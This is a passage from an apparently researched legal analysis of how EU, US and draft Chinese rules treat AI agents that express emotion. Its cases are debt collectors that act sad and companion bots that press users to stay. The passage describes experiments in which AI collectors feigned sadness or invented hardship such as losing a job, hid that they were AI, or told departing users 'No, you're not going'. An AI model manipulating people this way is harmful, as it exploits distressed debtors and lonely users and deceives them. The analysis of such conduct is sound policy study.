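The guidelines only partly settle whether an agent that learns to press frightened debtors is exploiting them. Accidental bias against poor people doesn't automatically count as exploitation, but it does when a company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them, can foresee significant harm and fails to correct the system. A company that tests how its agent treats people in money trouble may therefore have a duty to act on the results. Using a customer's financial situation to protect or support them is lawful, so the ban doesn't stop a lender from detecting hardship in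 order to offer better terms.

The guidelines apply the bans to some companion apps but not others. Their examples of harm include an app whose emotional cues make users dependent, encourage addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. A companion that seems human and uses emotion to be more engaging is outside the bans if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

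The message "I exist solely for you", sent to a user who is saying goodbye, fits the guidelines' description of a manipulative technique. In the farewell experiment, however, it kept people less than half a minute longer than an ordinary goodbye did, which is not significant harm. Under the guidelines, psychological harm can build up over time, so a regulator could argue that hundreds of such messages made a user dependent, but the regulator would need evidence covering months of use.

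### Reading emotion from a voice or from text

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, but not from the content of a text. EQ-Negotiator infers emotions only from the debtor's words, so it would fall outside the ban even if an employer used it on staff.

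The ban is narrow. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but this ban doesn't stop it from tracking customers' anger that way. Schools may not use voice or facial analysis to judge students' moods, though a robot that calms a child at home would not break the ban.

Emotion recognition from biometric data that the ban does not cover is classed as "high-risk", so it must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system in use before that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so a company has a reason to release a voice-reading collector before the deadline. The regulation also added bans on AI-generated intimate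 images without consent and on child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It did not change the wording of the bans on manipulation, exploitation and emotion inference.

A debt-collection agent that labels a debtor "angry" from the pitch of their voice will face the high-risk rules. One that infers the same label from a transcript of the call won't face them on that ground, even though its label can be just as wrong and affect the debtor just as much.

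### Saying that it is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that use biometric emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it.

Agents that negotiate or buy on someone's behalf have to disclose more. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that under the Commission's guidelines such an agent must reveal both that it is artificial and whom it represents. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will deal with a human, the provider should build in disclosure for every situation where it might.

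The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved the text of the transparency guidelines but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted. The duties in Article 50 applied from August, whether or not the guidelines had been formally adopted by then.

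For a debt collection agent that sounds sad, the duty to disclose may matter more than the ban on manipulation, because it applies without proof of harm. The loan collection experiments in which borrowers weren't told that the collector was an AI would be hard to repeat lawfully in the EU. Disclosure may also make the agent less effective, as it did in the loan renewal experiment. But the company doesn't have to tell debtors that its agent uses a sad tone to bring in money, so they can know that the collector is software, and whose software it is, without knowing how it chooses its tone.

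### Penalties and consumer law

A company that breaks one of the Article 5 bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone affected can complain to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this supervision highly fragmented.

Consumer law is probably a better tool than the AI Act against a debt-collection agent that expresses sadness to influence debtors. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, and it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the directive applies to companies that collect consumer debts. In judging whether a practice is aggressive, authorities consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave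 enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This could include a bereavement, which the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't cover. If the agent's log labelled a debtor as frightened or grieving, the company would also find it harder to deny that it knew.

The directive protects only consumers, so it wouldn't help a business like the one that owed $15,700. The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to strengthen consumer law against manipulative and addictive design. It doesn't yet bind anyone, because the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text.

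### American debt-collection law

The main US law on debt collection, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977, would not apply to the EmoDebt case. It covers only debts that people take on for personal, family or household purposes, and the debtor here is a business. It also applies mainly to companies that collect debts for others, and EmoDebt's agent works for the creditor.

If an outside agency used the agent to collect credit card debts, the Act would apply in full. It bans conduct whose natural consequence is to harass, oppress or abuse. One sad message would hardly meet that test, though repeated pressure on a plainly distressed person might. The Act also bans false, deceptive or misleading statements in connection with collecting a debt. Most federal courts ask how the least sophisticated consumer would understand a statement, and many disregard falsehoods too minor to affect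 a decision.

A debtor's case therefore depends heavily on what the agent says while expressing sadness. "I'm very sad that your account is overdue" is false if the software feels nothing, but a court might consider it too trivial to matter. "I'll lose my job if you don't pay today" is a false statement of fact that could easily change a debtor's decision. A collector that invented hardship, as EvoEmo's buyers did, would give a debtor a much stronger case. A debtor who wins can recover up to $1,000 on top of any actual loss.

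Other federal rules fill some of the gaps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by many creditors that collect their own debts. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans "abusive" practices in consumer finance, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect their own interests. That wording doesn't depend on the consumer's age, disability or income, so it could cover an agent that singles out people in temporary distress. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on automated calls, so a company generally needs a person's consent before calling them with one.

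### American companion laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

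New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies to AI companions that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm, and must tell users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and every three hours during a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

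Both states exempt customer service bots, so their laws normally wouldn't apply to the debt collector. The laws also don't ban bots from using guilt or flattery, or from begging a user to stay. The replies in the farewell experiment came long before a three-hour reminder would have appeared.

### Lawsuits and findings

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the design of the company's chatbots drew him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. For such a ruling, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided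 whether the chatbot caused the death.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT fostered his dependence on it and encouraged his suicidal plans. OpenAI has denied that it caused his death.

Regulators have gone further in Europe, where Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of the companion app Replika, €5 million in 2025. The authority found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had failed to verify their ages. The decision concerns personal data and children's access, not whether the app manipulated anyone.

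In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders to gather information, without accusing the companies of breaking the law.

### China's draft rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China took a more direct approach in December 2025, when it published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and communication and interact with the public emotionally. This definition depends more on how a service behaves than on its purpose, so it could arguably include an AI debt collector that expresses sadness.

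The draft bans "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, even without proof of significant harm. It also bars providers from making psychological control, dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when these become extreme, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Providers of emotional companions may not obstruct users who ask to leave. This rule would cover the reply "No, you're not going" and arguably the "one more thing" reply.

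Under the draft rules, minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions. Providers would have to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and could not offer them a simulation of a relative. The final rules may differ.

The duty to monitor dependence would make the drawbacks of distress detectors, sensitive records and false alarms, part of complying with the law.

### What falls between the rules

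| Situation | EU | United States | China's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collector acts sad | Banned under the AI Act only if significant harm is likely; consumer law may apply sooner | Depends on the debt, the collector and any false claim | Banned if it amounts to an emotional trap |
| A companion begs an adult to stay | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Not banned by the California and New York companion laws | Banned if it obstructs leaving |
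| An agent infers emotion from text | Outside the ban at work and in education | No general federal ban | Required for assessing users |

**Dealings between AI agents** fit poorly into all three systems. The EU's bans protect people, and a debtor's software agent isn't a person whose judgement could be impaired by a show of sadness, even though the debtor bears the loss from a bad deal. The US ban on false statements is more likely to apply because it covers any false means of collecting a debt. The nearest precedents concern lies told to a debtor's lawyer, and federal courts have disagreed on whether the Act covers those.

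No law requires a company to check whether the emotions its agent expresses suit the customer's culture. The AI Act's preamble cites cultural differences in emotional expression as a reason to distrust emotion recognition, but it sets no standard for what an agent may express. European consumer law might apply in some cases, because its "average consumer" test takes social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. A display that most people in one country would find threatening could therefore be judged by their reactions. A company that had its agent show more anger to one ethnic group could face a discrimination claim.

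The EU's bans apply throughout an agent's use, so if an agent that keeps learning becomes manipulative, it is unlawful from that point. The high-risk rules are harder to apply to such agents because they rely partly on an assessment before release. A change that the provider planned for and documented in that assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment. This is workable if the provider has set firm limits on what the agent can learn. But if the documents say only that the agent will "adapt its tone", the assessment reveals little about how the agent will behave a year later. China's draft would require a new security assessment after major changes, which raises the same question of when many small updates add up to a major change.

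### Too narrow or too restrictive

The argument that these laws are too narrow rests largely on their thresholds and exemptions. The AI Act's ban on manipulation requires significant harm to an individual, but emotional manipulation often does a little harm to many people. Its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities leaves out loneliness, the one companion apps are best placed to exploit. American law regulates collection agencies more strictly than original lenders, and the laws on AI companions exempt the service bots most likely to ask for money.

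The European Commission reads the bans narrowly because they carry the AI Act's highest fines. It also points out that consumer and data protection laws still apply to conduct below the bans' threshold. This argument is fairly convincing for consumer debts but weaker for a companion app that keeps lonely people talking, because a regulator may struggle to identify the purchase or other commercial decision that the app distorted.

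The opposite worry is that broad rules would take away emotional support that people value. A provider facing a large fine or a lawsuit might make its chatbot cold, or have it end a conversation at the first mention of despair. Someone who is isolated and can't afford a therapist could lose the only place where they talk about their feelings. This worry applies most to China's draft, under which an older widow could not talk to a simulation of her husband, even if it comforted her.

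The objection that restrictions would deprive users of helpful support applies less to the EU's bans. The guidelines permit engaging companions, music recommendations based on mood, and even a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, as long as significant harm is unlikely. The California and New York laws mostly require notices and crisis procedures, which still allow warm replies. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no clear health benefit, which also weakens the claim that most users would lose much, although a few may depend on the support.

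Both sides could accept rules about particular conduct more easily than rules about emotion in general. A law could forbid an agent to invent hardship, to claim that it will suffer if the user refuses, or to obstruct someone who wants to leave. Such a law would not require anyone to measure harm or decide who is vulnerable. A chatbot could still tell a grieving user that it was sorry to hear the news. The sad debt collector would have to drop any story about losing its job. It could still call the overdue account sad news, but a court would have to decide whether that was a claim about its feelings or a manner of speaking.
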